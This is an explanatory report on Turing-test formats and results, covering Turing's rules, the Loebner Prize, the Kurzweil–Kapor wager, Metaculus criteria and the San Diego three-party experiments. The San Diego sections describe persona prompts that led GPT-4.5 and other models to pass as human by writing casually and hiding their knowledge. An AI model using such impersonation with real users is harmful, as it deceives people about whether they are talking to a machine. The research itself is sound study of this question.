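# The adversarial Turing test and large language models: what interrogators detect and what they miss

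## The imitation game and what makes a version of it adversarial

The Turing test is a test of whether a machine can converse in writing so much like a person that a human questioner cannot tell the two apart. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", and for decades no program came close to passing. That changed with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), people questioned a hidden human and a hidden machine side by side for five minutes. They judged GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to be the human in 73% of its games when it was suitably instructed.

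Those questioners were undergraduates and paid online participants. A harder test would use questioners who know how language models behave, give them hours to ask questions, and have the human participants try to prove that they are human. Nobody has reported a model passing such a test, though this doesn't mean that a model has failed one.

### Turing's game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts from a parlour game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that voices don't reveal who is who. Turing then asked what would happen if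 a machine took the man's part. The two hidden players are now usually called witnesses, a term Turing himself used at one point.

Some readers have concluded that the machine should impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely, because Turing later has a man play the part of B and elsewhere describes the machine as pretending to be a man.

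Because the players communicate by typing, the interrogator can't judge them by looks, voice or strength but can ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined witness pauses for about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. An immediate, correct answer would reveal that the witness was a machine.

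Turing's criterion compares how often interrogators are wrong in the man-woman game with how often they are wrong when a machine takes the man's place. The machine does well if they are wrong as often as before or, on Proudfoot's reading in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, at least as often. Experimenters rarely measure the error rate for the man-woman game. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) measured it in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, where interrogators were right in 16 of 37 man-woman games, or 43%. A machine would have to hold interrogators to about that figure, which is slightly harder than holding them to the 50% expected from guessing, though with so few games the uncertainty runs from 28% to 59%.

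Turing's better-known numbers come from a different passage, where he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) state in *Who are you?* that this forecast about machines around the year 2000 is not part of the criterion, though people have often treated it as one. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, reportedly "passed" at an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the announcement relied on the 70% figure, which Temtsin and colleagues consider a misreading.

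Whether a model passes can depend on the standard used. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, GPT-4.5 also played with only an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human and some background information. Interrogators then identified the real person in 64% of games. The model passes if Turing's forecast is treated as the pass mark, but fails if the standard is chance performance or the 43% of the man-woman game.

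### The jury of 1952

Turing changed the rules of the imitation game in a BBC radio discussion recorded on 10 January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In the published transcript, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the lone interrogator and judges repeatedly, sometimes facing a machine and sometimes a real man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

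Turing also wanted a jury that "should not be expert about machines". Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, connect this with a chess experiment Turing described in 1948. The judge in that experiment was also a layman, a "rather poor" chess player who faced either another poor player or a chess program that a person worked through by hand, and tried to tell which.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, offers two reasons for Turing's choice of ordinary judges. Turing had observed in 1948 that people who can explain and predict a thing's behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent, so he could expect experts to explain away whatever a machine did. Also, a machine that passed with ordinary judges would mark a change in how the public saw machines, which specialists might be too close to notice. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024)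 adds that the choice makes the test somewhat easier for the machine, and presents it as a half-serious challenge to critics who were sure of human superiority.

All this counts against the claim that Turing's test requires expert interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues, who set out to follow Turing's instructions closely, excluded students of computer science and philosophy from their machine game for this reason. There are still good reasons to use expert interrogators, such as finding out whether anyone can still catch a model.

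Turing himself endorsed other demanding features of the test. Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that he said on the radio that the judge could ask "Anything" and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks". Asked about a test with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred", Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance. His 1950 paper gave a forecast of fifty years, but the two forecasts seem to concern tests of different severity, since five minutes of questioning with a 30% error rate is much less demanding than open-ended questioning.

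### One witness or two

In the 1952 format, a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human or a machine. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) notes that Turing had already mentioned a single-witness form in 1950, under the name "viva voce". The main 1950 game is a three-party test, in which the interrogator talks to one human and one AI witness and says which is the human. It is usually scored by the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. The interrogator's accuracy is the share of games in which they pick correctly, so a win rate of 35% means an accuracy of 65%.

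Jones and Bergen expect the three-party form to be harder for a machine, partly because the interrogator can compare it with a real person instead of an imagined one, and partly because the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is a machine and so cannot judge both witnesses to be human.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose trusting interrogators in two-party games judge real people human 90% of the time and a certain machine human 60% of the time. A headline could fairly report that the machine fooled most of the people it talked to. Now pair the same machine with the same people in three-party games. Assume that each interrogator forms two separate impressions at the old rates and flips a coin when the impressions agree. Out of 100 games:

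- In 36 the person seems human and the machine does not, so the interrogator is right.
- In 6 it is the other way round, and the interrogator is wrong.
- In 58 the impressions agree (54 times both seem human, 4 times neither does), and the coin gives 29 right answers and 29 wrong ones.

The machine wins 35 games. More generally, if interrogators judge the machine human with probability *m* and real people human with probability *h*, the win rate on these assumptions is 1/2 + (*m* − *h*)/2. To reach 50%, the machine has to be judged human as often as real people are, so it can fool most interrogators and still fall short.

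The calculation so far uses only the base rate. The interrogator can lower the figure further by comparing the two conversations in the 54 games where both witnesses seem human and judging which witness seems more human. If that judgment is right two times in three, the machine's wins drop from 35 to 26.

Real results show a similar gap. In an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, summarised by Wellyanto and colleagues, interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. The formula would convert these figures to a win rate of about 42%, but this is a rough estimate because the formula assumes that impressions are independent.

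Suspicious interrogators can reverse this difference. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, recounts Turing's concern that jurors, embarrassed at the thought of a machine fooling them, would answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration". In a two-party test, both a perfect imitation and every human would fail before such a jury. In a three-party test, the interrogator must choose which of two participants is human, so a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

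### Settings that make a test harder

In this report, a test is adversarial if informed interrogators try to expose the machine, human witnesses try to show that they are human, and the interrogators have time to probe. Each condition is a matter of degree, and an experimenter can apply one strictly and the others loosely.

| Setting | Easier for the machine | Harder for the machine | Turing's own rules |
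|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator's knowledge | Little idea of how models behave | Works with models or studies them | Not expert about machines |
| Incentive | Flat fee or course credit | Money for each right answer | None given |
| Practice | A few games, no feedback | Many games, with the truth after each | Many judgements; nothing on feedback |
| Human witness's effort | Idle chat | Active help to the interrogator | Active help |
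| Duration | Minutes | Hours | No limit set |
| Questions and tools | Fixed topic, no aids | Any question, outside aids | Any question; nothing on aids |

Interrogators' knowledge is often the first thing people think of changing to make the test more adversarial, but the evidence that it matters is thinner than one might expect. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much participants said they knew about language models, or how often they used chatbots. But undergraduates' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor measure of expertise. Jones and Bergen list expert interrogators, incentives, practice with feedback, and sessions of an hour or more as future work.

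Published designs include incentives that other tests could copy. Wellyanto and colleagues, whose game asks interrogators to tell a friend from someone imitating that friend, put $10 on each round among human players. A right guess earned the interrogator and the genuine friend $5 each, while a wrong one gave the impersonator the full $10. This gives the genuine friend the same interest as the interrogator, as in Turing's game. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes an "enhanced" test that combines a bonus payment with a quiz beforehand.

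The machine's win rate also depends on how hard the human witnesses try, which is easy to overlook. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if the human witnesses get bored and type "idk" and "lol", and interrogators judge them human only 60% of the time instead of 90%, the machine's win rate rises from 35% to 50% and it passes without having changed at all.

Duration limits which questions are worth asking. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median length was eight messages, so interrogators had no chance to mention a detail and return to it twenty exchanges later. Wellyanto and colleagues also restricted what interrogators could ask, barring questions that would end their game at once, such as what someone gave a friend for a birthday. Proudfoot holds that Turing's test excludes the trick questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, such as a sentence about Lincoln's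 assassination with an ambiguous "he". That exclusion is hard to reconcile with letting the interrogator ask "anything", and there is no reason to impose it in an adversarial test.

By the usual rule, GPT-4.5 with its bare instruction passed with one group of people and failed with another. It won 42% of its games against online participants, which is not significantly below chance, and 28% against undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, which is. Only some background information in the model's instructions, fitted to each group, differed. The pass is weak, since it rests on 76 games. Adding a persona prompt, which told the model to play a particular kind of person who writes in a particular way, raised its win rate above 50% with both groups. A pass or fail therefore applies only to a model with a given prompt, facing a given group of people under given rules.

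### What "passed" can mean

The weakest claim is that a machine fooled some people. This has been true since the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picks out keywords in the user's message and follows scripted rules to turn them into a reply, often the kind of question a psychotherapist might ask. It has no model of what the words mean, but people credited it with understanding, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. ELIZA still won 23% of its games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments. Gonçalves blames Weizenbaum for turning Turing's question about machine learning into one about human gullibility, and quotes Weizenbaum's description of the ELIZA experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test". Wellyanto and colleagues, however, report that he objected when others treated the program as a candidate for the test.

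A stronger claim is that interrogators did no better than chance, which is what experimenters usually mean today when they announce a pass. But interrogators who pay no attention and guess will also score 50%. ELIZA serves as a control for this. The same participants picked the real person over ELIZA about three times in four, so they were evidently trying, and the test could detect a large difference. It cannot rule out subtler differences that they did not think to look for.

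A 73% win rate counts against the strongest claim, that no interrogator could do better than chance. If interrogators pick the machine as the human that often, the two kinds of conversation must differ in something they respond to, and an interrogator who knew about this preference could reverse each verdict and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen anticipate part of this objection by noting that real people also vary in how human they seem, so some would beat others more than half the time. That is a fair defence of the word "pass" in the second sense, but a better interrogator could still exploit the difference.

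One reliable interrogator would refute the strongest claim, and that interrogator does not have to be a person or take part in the conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) asks language models to pick out the human in 557 pairs of dialogues from Jones and Bergen's experiment.

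## The long tests written into prizes, wagers and forecasts

People wrote the rules for harder tests before there were models that might pass them. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on the outcome of a test with two-hour interviews. Since 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus have estimated when a machine will pass a test in which every human participant is an expert on AI.

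### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, an American business owner, launched the Loebner Prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. A committee spent almost two years planning the first contest. Stuart Shieber reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that ten interrogators scored ten hidden witnesses, six of which were programs. In the early contests each witness kept to a single topic. The first winner's topic was "whimsical conversation", which suited a program that couldn't follow an argument. The organisers dropped the restriction in 1995.

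Every year the program that seemed most human won a small prize, $2,000 at first, even if it had fooled nobody. To win the larger prizes, a program had to pass the test. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a program would earn a silver medal and $25,000 for fooling half the interrogators in text, and a gold medal and $100,000 if it could also respond in speech and pictures. The BBC reported in its coverage of the 2015 contest that any bot that fooled half the judges would win $100,000 and end the competition, so the terms may have changed by then.

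Luck matters a lot with a panel of only four interrogators, as in 2014 and 2015. If each interrogator compares a program with a person and decides independently, a perfect imitation would fool at least two of the four in 69% of contests. A program with a 25% chance of fooling each interrogator would do so in 26%. Nobody won the silver medal in nearly thirty years, so most entrants were probably easier to spot than the second program.

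Interrogators had five minutes with each witness in 2003, five minutes with a program and a person together in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes with both from 2010. In 2008 a program called Elbot fooled three of twelve interrogators. TechNewsWorld reported this as very close to a pass, because the pass mark was 30% of the interrogators, but a silver medal would have required fooling six.

The organisers changed the rules often, and the available rules don't explain how they chose or instructed the interrogators. Commentators have paid even less attention to the hidden humans. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, Hill finds no discussion of what the hidden human should do when an interrogator asks something personal or sets a puzzle. That person might answer, dismiss the puzzle as silly, or sulk.

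Loebner died in 2016, and the contest last took its traditional form in 2018, at Bletchley Park. The organiser explained in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019) that it had become unsustainable because it needed sponsors and the venue gave it too little public exposure to attract any. Entrants had also complained about the restrictions.

In 2019 the contest became part of a four-day exhibition in Swansea, where members of the public talked to programs they knew were programs, with no hidden humans. AISB (2019), the AI society that had run the contest since 2014, reported that Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won. The contest was not held again, and no program ever won the silver or gold medal. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous". The last contest with hidden humans took place more than four years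 before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the prize provides no evidence about how such a model would have done.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 for charity on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for long-term wagers. Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He argued that people learn mainly through their bodies, senses and feelings, and never write down most of what they learn this way. He concluded that a machine that had learned from books couldn't fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

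Kurzweil replied that written language is enough to express human-level thinking, and that a competent judge can use it to ask about any part of human knowledge. He thought no set of tricks would let an unintelligent machine pass. He also thought the machine had a harder job than the human witnesses, because it had to invent a life story and keep it consistent, while they could use their own.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three appoints three interrogators and three human witnesses whom the interrogators don't know personally or by reputation. Each interrogator chats by text for two hours with each witness and for two hours with the computer. One trial therefore takes eight hours per interrogator, or 24 hours in total. A session consists of at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews.

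The human witnesses are told to respond "in as human a way as possible", but they don't have to tell the truth and may invent their histories. This could help the machine, because a person inventing a childhood may also contradict themselves, so an interrogator who catches a contradiction can't be sure of having found the computer.

The rules don't require interrogators to know about AI. They do exclude anyone who enhances their intelligence with machine intelligence, including an external computer, so an interrogator presumably couldn't use a language model to assess the transcript.

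The computer has to meet two conditions:

- **Human determination.** Each interrogator labels every witness human or machine. At least two of the three interrogators must label the computer human.
- **Rank order.** Each interrogator ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median rank of two of the three people.

The rules don't specify how many of the three or more trials the computer has to pass.

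Only Kurzweil or his designee, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before the final one in 2029, so a laboratory that copied the procedure on its own initiative would not settle the bet. Kurzweil has not tried to claim victory on easier tests. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he was unimpressed by Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

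### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has stricter requirements for the participants. Its three adjectives have the following definitions:

- A test is long if the AI communicates with the interrogators for at least two consecutive hours.
- It is informed if all the interrogators and all the human witnesses have an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and the ways it fails.
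- It is adversarial if the interrogators do their best to unmask the AI and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human. Everyone should understand that their role is to make the AI lose.

The question doesn't specify the number of interrogators or human witnesses, and it allows any format or medium that includes natural language. Its wording on time is loose enough that someone could argue that twelve interrogators who each spend ten minutes with the AI, one after another, add up to two consecutive hours. The wager avoids this problem by requiring two hours for each interview.

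The pass mark is surprisingly low given all these demands on the participants. At least half of the interrogators must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses, which means at least one witness if there are five.

The test also becomes easier to pass as more human witnesses take part. With only one, the AI must rank above that person to rank above 20% of the witnesses, so the rule becomes the familiar 50% win rate. An interrogator guessing at random would rank the AI above a lone human witness half the time, but above at least one of five human witnesses five times in six.

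### One set of rankings under two rules

In an example with invented numbers, three interrogators rank a computer and three people (Ada, Ben and Cleo) on the wager's scale, where 4 is the most human. Each interrogator labels only the lowest-ranked witness a machine.

| | Computer | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Interrogator 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Interrogator 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
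| Median | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Under the wager, the computer meets the human-determination condition, because Interrogators 1 and 2 take Ada for the machine. It fails the rank-order condition, and therefore the trial, because its median rank of 2 is better than Ada's but worse than Ben's and Cleo's.

The computer passes under the Metaculus rule, provided that the participants are experts and the other conditions hold. Two of the three interrogators (67%) place it above Ada, one of the three human witnesses (33%), and both percentages meet their thresholds. One unconvincing human witness is therefore enough for the computer to pass, even though every interrogator found Ben and Cleo more human than the computer.

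If Interrogators 1 and 2 had each swapped the computer with the person ranked just above it, its median rank would have risen to 3, equal to Ben's, and it would have passed under both rules.

With three interrogators and three human witnesses, any computer that meets the wager's rank-order condition also clears the Metaculus threshold, but a computer can clear the threshold without meeting the condition. A computer fails the Metaculus threshold if at least two interrogators rank it last, which gives it a median rank of 1. It could then meet the wager's condition only if two of the people also had medians of 1. This is impossible because there are only three last places, and the computer already has at least two.

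A perfect imitation could still fail under either rule. If the interrogators can't tell the witnesses apart and rank them at random, the computer clears the Metaculus threshold in 84% of trials and meets both of the wager's conditions in 56%. The wager doesn't say how many trials the computer must pass, which matters because a perfect imitation would pass at least one of three independent trials 92% of the time, but all three only 18% of the time. The committee will have to choose one of these standards, or something in between, before the 2029 session, and it would be better to choose before anyone has seen a result.

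### No one has held the test

As of December 2026, nobody has reported holding a test that meets either set of rules with any machine, including GPT-4.5 and models released in 2026. No machine has passed the long adversarial test because nobody has tried to hold one. Even the 15-minute games in Jones and Bergen's replication were only an eighth as long as one interview in the wager. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two language models have passed, but that claim can refer only to shorter tests.

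In October 2025, the median forecast of 175 forecasters on the Metaculus question was that a machine would pass by 10 May 2029. The middle half of the forecast ran from 9 November 2026 to October 2033, so forecasters gave a machine roughly a one-in-four chance of passing before the earlier date, which has now gone by without a test.

Forecasts for the wager vary more. Barnett (2020) put the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* to Metaculus users, who gave an 85% chance in October 2025. Manifold's *AGI When?* quotes an earlier Metaculus figure of about 88% from when that market opened, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games did not make forecasters more confident.

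Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were more doubtful. In July 2025, they put the probability at 60% in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* By November, two similar markets listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52% and 55%.

These percentages are poor measures of what the machines can do, because a machine can pass only if someone enters it and the test takes place. If forecasters were certain that a suitable machine would pass but saw only a 60% chance of a proper test with a serious entrant, they should answer 60%. *AGI When?* tries to avoid this problem by asking in what year a machine will exist that could pass a high-quality adversarial test, but someone would then have to decide that a machine could pass without seeing it do so.

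One trader in the discussion there knew of no planned tests, and another said that Long Bets appears committed to holding one in 2029. The second trader also argued that no company will train a model to lie as well as the test requires, so Kapor should win under the bet's literal terms. The five-minute experiments give some reason to doubt this, since GPT-4.5 needed only a persona prompt to pose as a person. It is unknown whether a prompt would be enough for two hours of questions about an invented life.

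Cost seems a weaker explanation. A session of three trials would take 72 hours of interrogators' time and 54 hours of human witnesses' time, which is modest for a psychology experiment, although finding experts would add to the expense. Lack of interest may matter more. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), which introduces an article in Science on new ways to evaluate AI, notes that the Turing test was largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago. Laboratories have little to gain from a machine good at pretending to be human, and an independent group couldn't settle the wager by holding its own session.

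### Which conditions count

Some people would reserve the word "passed" for tests of this kind. Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about whether a machine would succeed, but both assumed that a capable interrogator would be trying to catch it. According to the explanation of the Metaculus criteria reproduced on Manifold, an AI should find such a test extremely difficult without extensive knowledge of the world, common sense, skill at deception and reasoning at least as good as a person's. Five minutes of small talk may require none of these. A trader on the same page adds that the test deliberately demands more than intelligence, so that a pass would leave no room for doubt.

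The main reply is that the stricter rules go beyond what Turing asked for, since he wanted a jury without expertise in machines. Robby Garner, whose programs won the Loebner Prize in 1998 and 1999, makes a similar case in the discussion below *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)*. He says the later contests were ruined by the use of experts and journalists as judges and by the screening questions for finalists. He thinks Turing meant ordinary people to decide, and that both the interrogators and the human witnesses should be representative of the population.

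Kurzweil defends his additions by saying that Turing left open how long the interview should last and how sophisticated the judge should be. This is a fair reading of the main game in the 1950 paper, but Turing did describe the judges he wanted in his 1952 broadcast.

The case for using experts doesn't depend on Turing's support, because a panel of undergraduates can't show whether people who study language models full-time could still tell a machine from a human. Garner's representative panel instead measures how often an ordinary person would mistake a machine for a human, which may be more useful to someone worried about fraud.

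The disagreement affects wider arguments about machine intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed the test and therefore show signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who think they haven't passed. Some people in the last group may accept every published result but have a harder test in mind. Stating the test's conditions would remove that part of the dispute.

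## The San Diego three-party experiments

The best evidence that a language model can pass a Turing test comes from experiments that Jones and Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego. They released the first results in March 2025. The final paper, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026, adds an experiment with 15-minute games.

In the paper's title, "standard" refers to the three-party test with ordinary people and a five-minute limit. Jones and Bergen don't claim that a model has passed anything like the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager.

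### How a game worked

The first participants were 126 psychology undergraduates, with an average age of 21, who received course credit. After analysing their games, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. This group's average age was 39. The two groups played 1,023 usable games between them.

Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order. The interrogator saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with one witness on each side, and started both conversations. Messages could contain up to 300 characters, and players could send only one at a time. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. They didn't find out whether they were right.

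The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation. A typical interrogator therefore sent each witness only about four messages before deciding.

The software also concealed some differences between people and machines. It delayed each of the machine's replies according to the lengths of the reply and the message before it, so that an instant answer wouldn't give the machine away. The 300-character limit ruled out the long answers that chatbots often give. The one-message-at-a-time rule probably also stopped people from sending several short messages in a row, as many do when they text friends. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticises an earlier online game, Human or Not?, because its fixed turns and message limits made people and machines communicate more alike, and part of that criticism also applies to the San Diego games.

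### The machines and their instructions

Four programs played: GPT-4.5, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. A basic prompt told each language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also contained the human participants' instructions, a description of the interface, news from after the model's training, and facts that the other players would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses offered in San Diego.

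GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played some games with only this prompt and others with a persona prompt added. The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. *Inverse Turing Bench*, which reuses the transcripts, describes the character as a "chill" and "nerdy" college student. Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of those two models without it, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA.

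Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They then collected new games so that chance successes in the exploratory study couldn't inflate the final results. The figures still describe a persona and models selected for their performance, and another persona might do worse.

In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones says that one of the main difficulties was stopping the model from behaving like ChatGPT. It had to use sentence fragments, as people do when they text. Spelling mistakes were harder to imitate. When told to try hard to misspell words, a model put an error in every word, and the errors were unconvincing. Jones suspects that models aren't good at predicting which wrong keys people hit.

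### Win rates

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

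Jones and Bergen preregistered the prediction that interrogators wouldn't be able to tell the two models with personas from real people. A model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over the real person significantly more often than chance. Prolific workers also chose LLaMa with the persona more often than the real person. LLaMa's 45% win rate among undergraduates was not significantly different from chance.

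Without the persona, LLaMa had the same mixed result as GPT-4.5: it passed with the Prolific workers and failed with the undergraduates.

### ELIZA as a check on the interrogators

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators were trying. Interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games and performed well above chance in both groups.

GPT-4o was a more informative check. It writes far more fluently than ELIZA, but interrogators identified it as the machine slightly more often, in 79% of games. They could evidently recognise a modern language model that had no assigned persona. Without a persona, even GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

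*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* is less favourable, treating the failure to catch ELIZA more often as a sign that something was wrong with the experiment. A rough estimate of the problem's size assumes that some interrogators guessed and the rest always caught ELIZA. Since guessers would pick ELIZA as the human half the time, its 23% win rate would mean that about 46% of the verdicts were guesses.

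Even that much guessing would not explain GPT-4.5's success, because guesses pull every win rate towards 50%. If 46% of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 with the persona were also guesses, interrogators must have chosen it over the real person in about 93% of the remaining verdicts to produce an overall rate of 73%.

Guessing matters more for the narrow passes. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its games against Prolific workers, and ELIZA won 27%. On the same assumptions, about 55% of this group's verdicts were guesses, and the interrogators who weren't guessing judged GPT-4.5 to be the human only about a third of the time. It may have passed with this group mainly because so many interrogators weren't paying attention.

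The true share of guesses is probably lower than these figures, because many people had a reason for choosing ELIZA. Some said it had been sarcastic, and one wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". These interrogators were paying attention, but they pictured AI as polite and helpful, and a crude program from the 1960s didn't fit that picture.

### What the persona changed

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. The two models did about equally well without it, so GPT-4.5 had an advantage only with the persona prompt. Jones suggested to Popular Science that very large models have better social skills than smaller ones, and said that GPT-4.5 is rumoured to be among the largest. That would fit these results, but two models are too few to establish that size is the cause.

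Jones and Bergen defend their use of prompts against the possible objection that a model which needs so much coaching hasn't really passed. They argue that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. They add that a developer could train the prompted behavior into a model instead. Their reply seems right if the question is whether interrogators can catch a machine, since anyone who entered a model in a serious test would use the best prompt they could find.

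Without coaching, the models didn't work out that they should write casually and hide how much they knew, even though the basic prompt told them what the game was and what they had to achieve. In UC San Diego's press release about the results, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take. The experiments don't show whether newer models still have this weakness, because GPT-5, the only newer one tested, always had the persona.

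A related objection is that the models won through superficial tricks, such as slang and loose grammar. Jones and Bergen accept that these matter but argue that they can't be enough to win. Each game compares the model with a real person, so to win half its games, the model has to seem more human than half of its opponents.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If interrogators judge mainly by style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person on style alone. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with the persona prompt, which gave it no new ability to reason. LLaMa's results are better evidence against the objection. LLaMa had the same persona prompt and won far fewer games, so the instructions alone didn't determine how convincing a model was.

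Jones also says in the UC San Diego press release that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans. Anyone can copy a prompt that works, but finding this one took a lot of trial and error. The results apply only to short conversations between strangers.

### Why the undergraduates did better

Every machine did worse against the undergraduates than against the Prolific workers. The undergraduates picked the real person in 61% of their games, while the Prolific workers did so in 47%. The gap was largest for LLaMa, at 19 percentage points with the persona and 21 without it, and smallest for GPT-4.5 with the persona, at 6 points.

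Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on common ground by asking about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. This probably helped, but only to a limited extent. The students still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over another student in 69% of games, and the prompts had given the models some campus information. The students were also better at catching ELIZA, which doesn't require local knowledge.

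Undergraduates set more logic and mathematics problems, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. This difference can't explain much of the gap in accuracy, because undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies. Their advantage was greatest when they asked about logic, mathematics or current events.

The human witnesses may also have made a difference. Each group supplied its own, so the undergraduates compared the machines with other students, while the Prolific workers compared them with people who were 39 on average. A machine posing as a slang-using teenager might have an advantage over a middle-aged person who writes in full sentences, but the gap for LLaMa was just as large without the persona, so this can't be the whole explanation. An experimenter could separate the effect of the interrogators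 from that of the witnesses by having undergraduates question Prolific workers and vice versa.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

In the original experiments, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa and less accurate against ELIZA in longer games, but overall there was no significant relationship between game length and accuracy. This pattern is hard to interpret because interrogators could stop whenever they liked. Someone who recognised ELIZA at once might finish early, while someone unsure would carry on.

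For the 15-minute experiment, Jones and Bergen therefore made every game run the full time. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games. Each person played twice as interrogator and twice as witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. They gave both language models the persona prompt.

- GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150).
- LLaMa won 56% (84 of 151).
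- ELIZA won 17% (16 of 95).

Both language models passed again. GPT-5's win rate was above chance with borderline significance, and LLaMa's did not differ significantly from chance. The conversations had a median of 22 messages, so interrogators sent each witness about 11 messages instead of four.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the original results weren't caused by a shortage of time. That is fair regarding the pass, but the extra time may still have helped interrogators. Against Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's overall rate in the five-minute games was also 56%, but that figure includes the undergraduates. Neither drop is statistically significant on its own, and the participants were different people, but both drops are consistent with time helping.

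GPT-5's 59% is also well below the 76% GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific workers. It is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the longer games and how much from the change of model.

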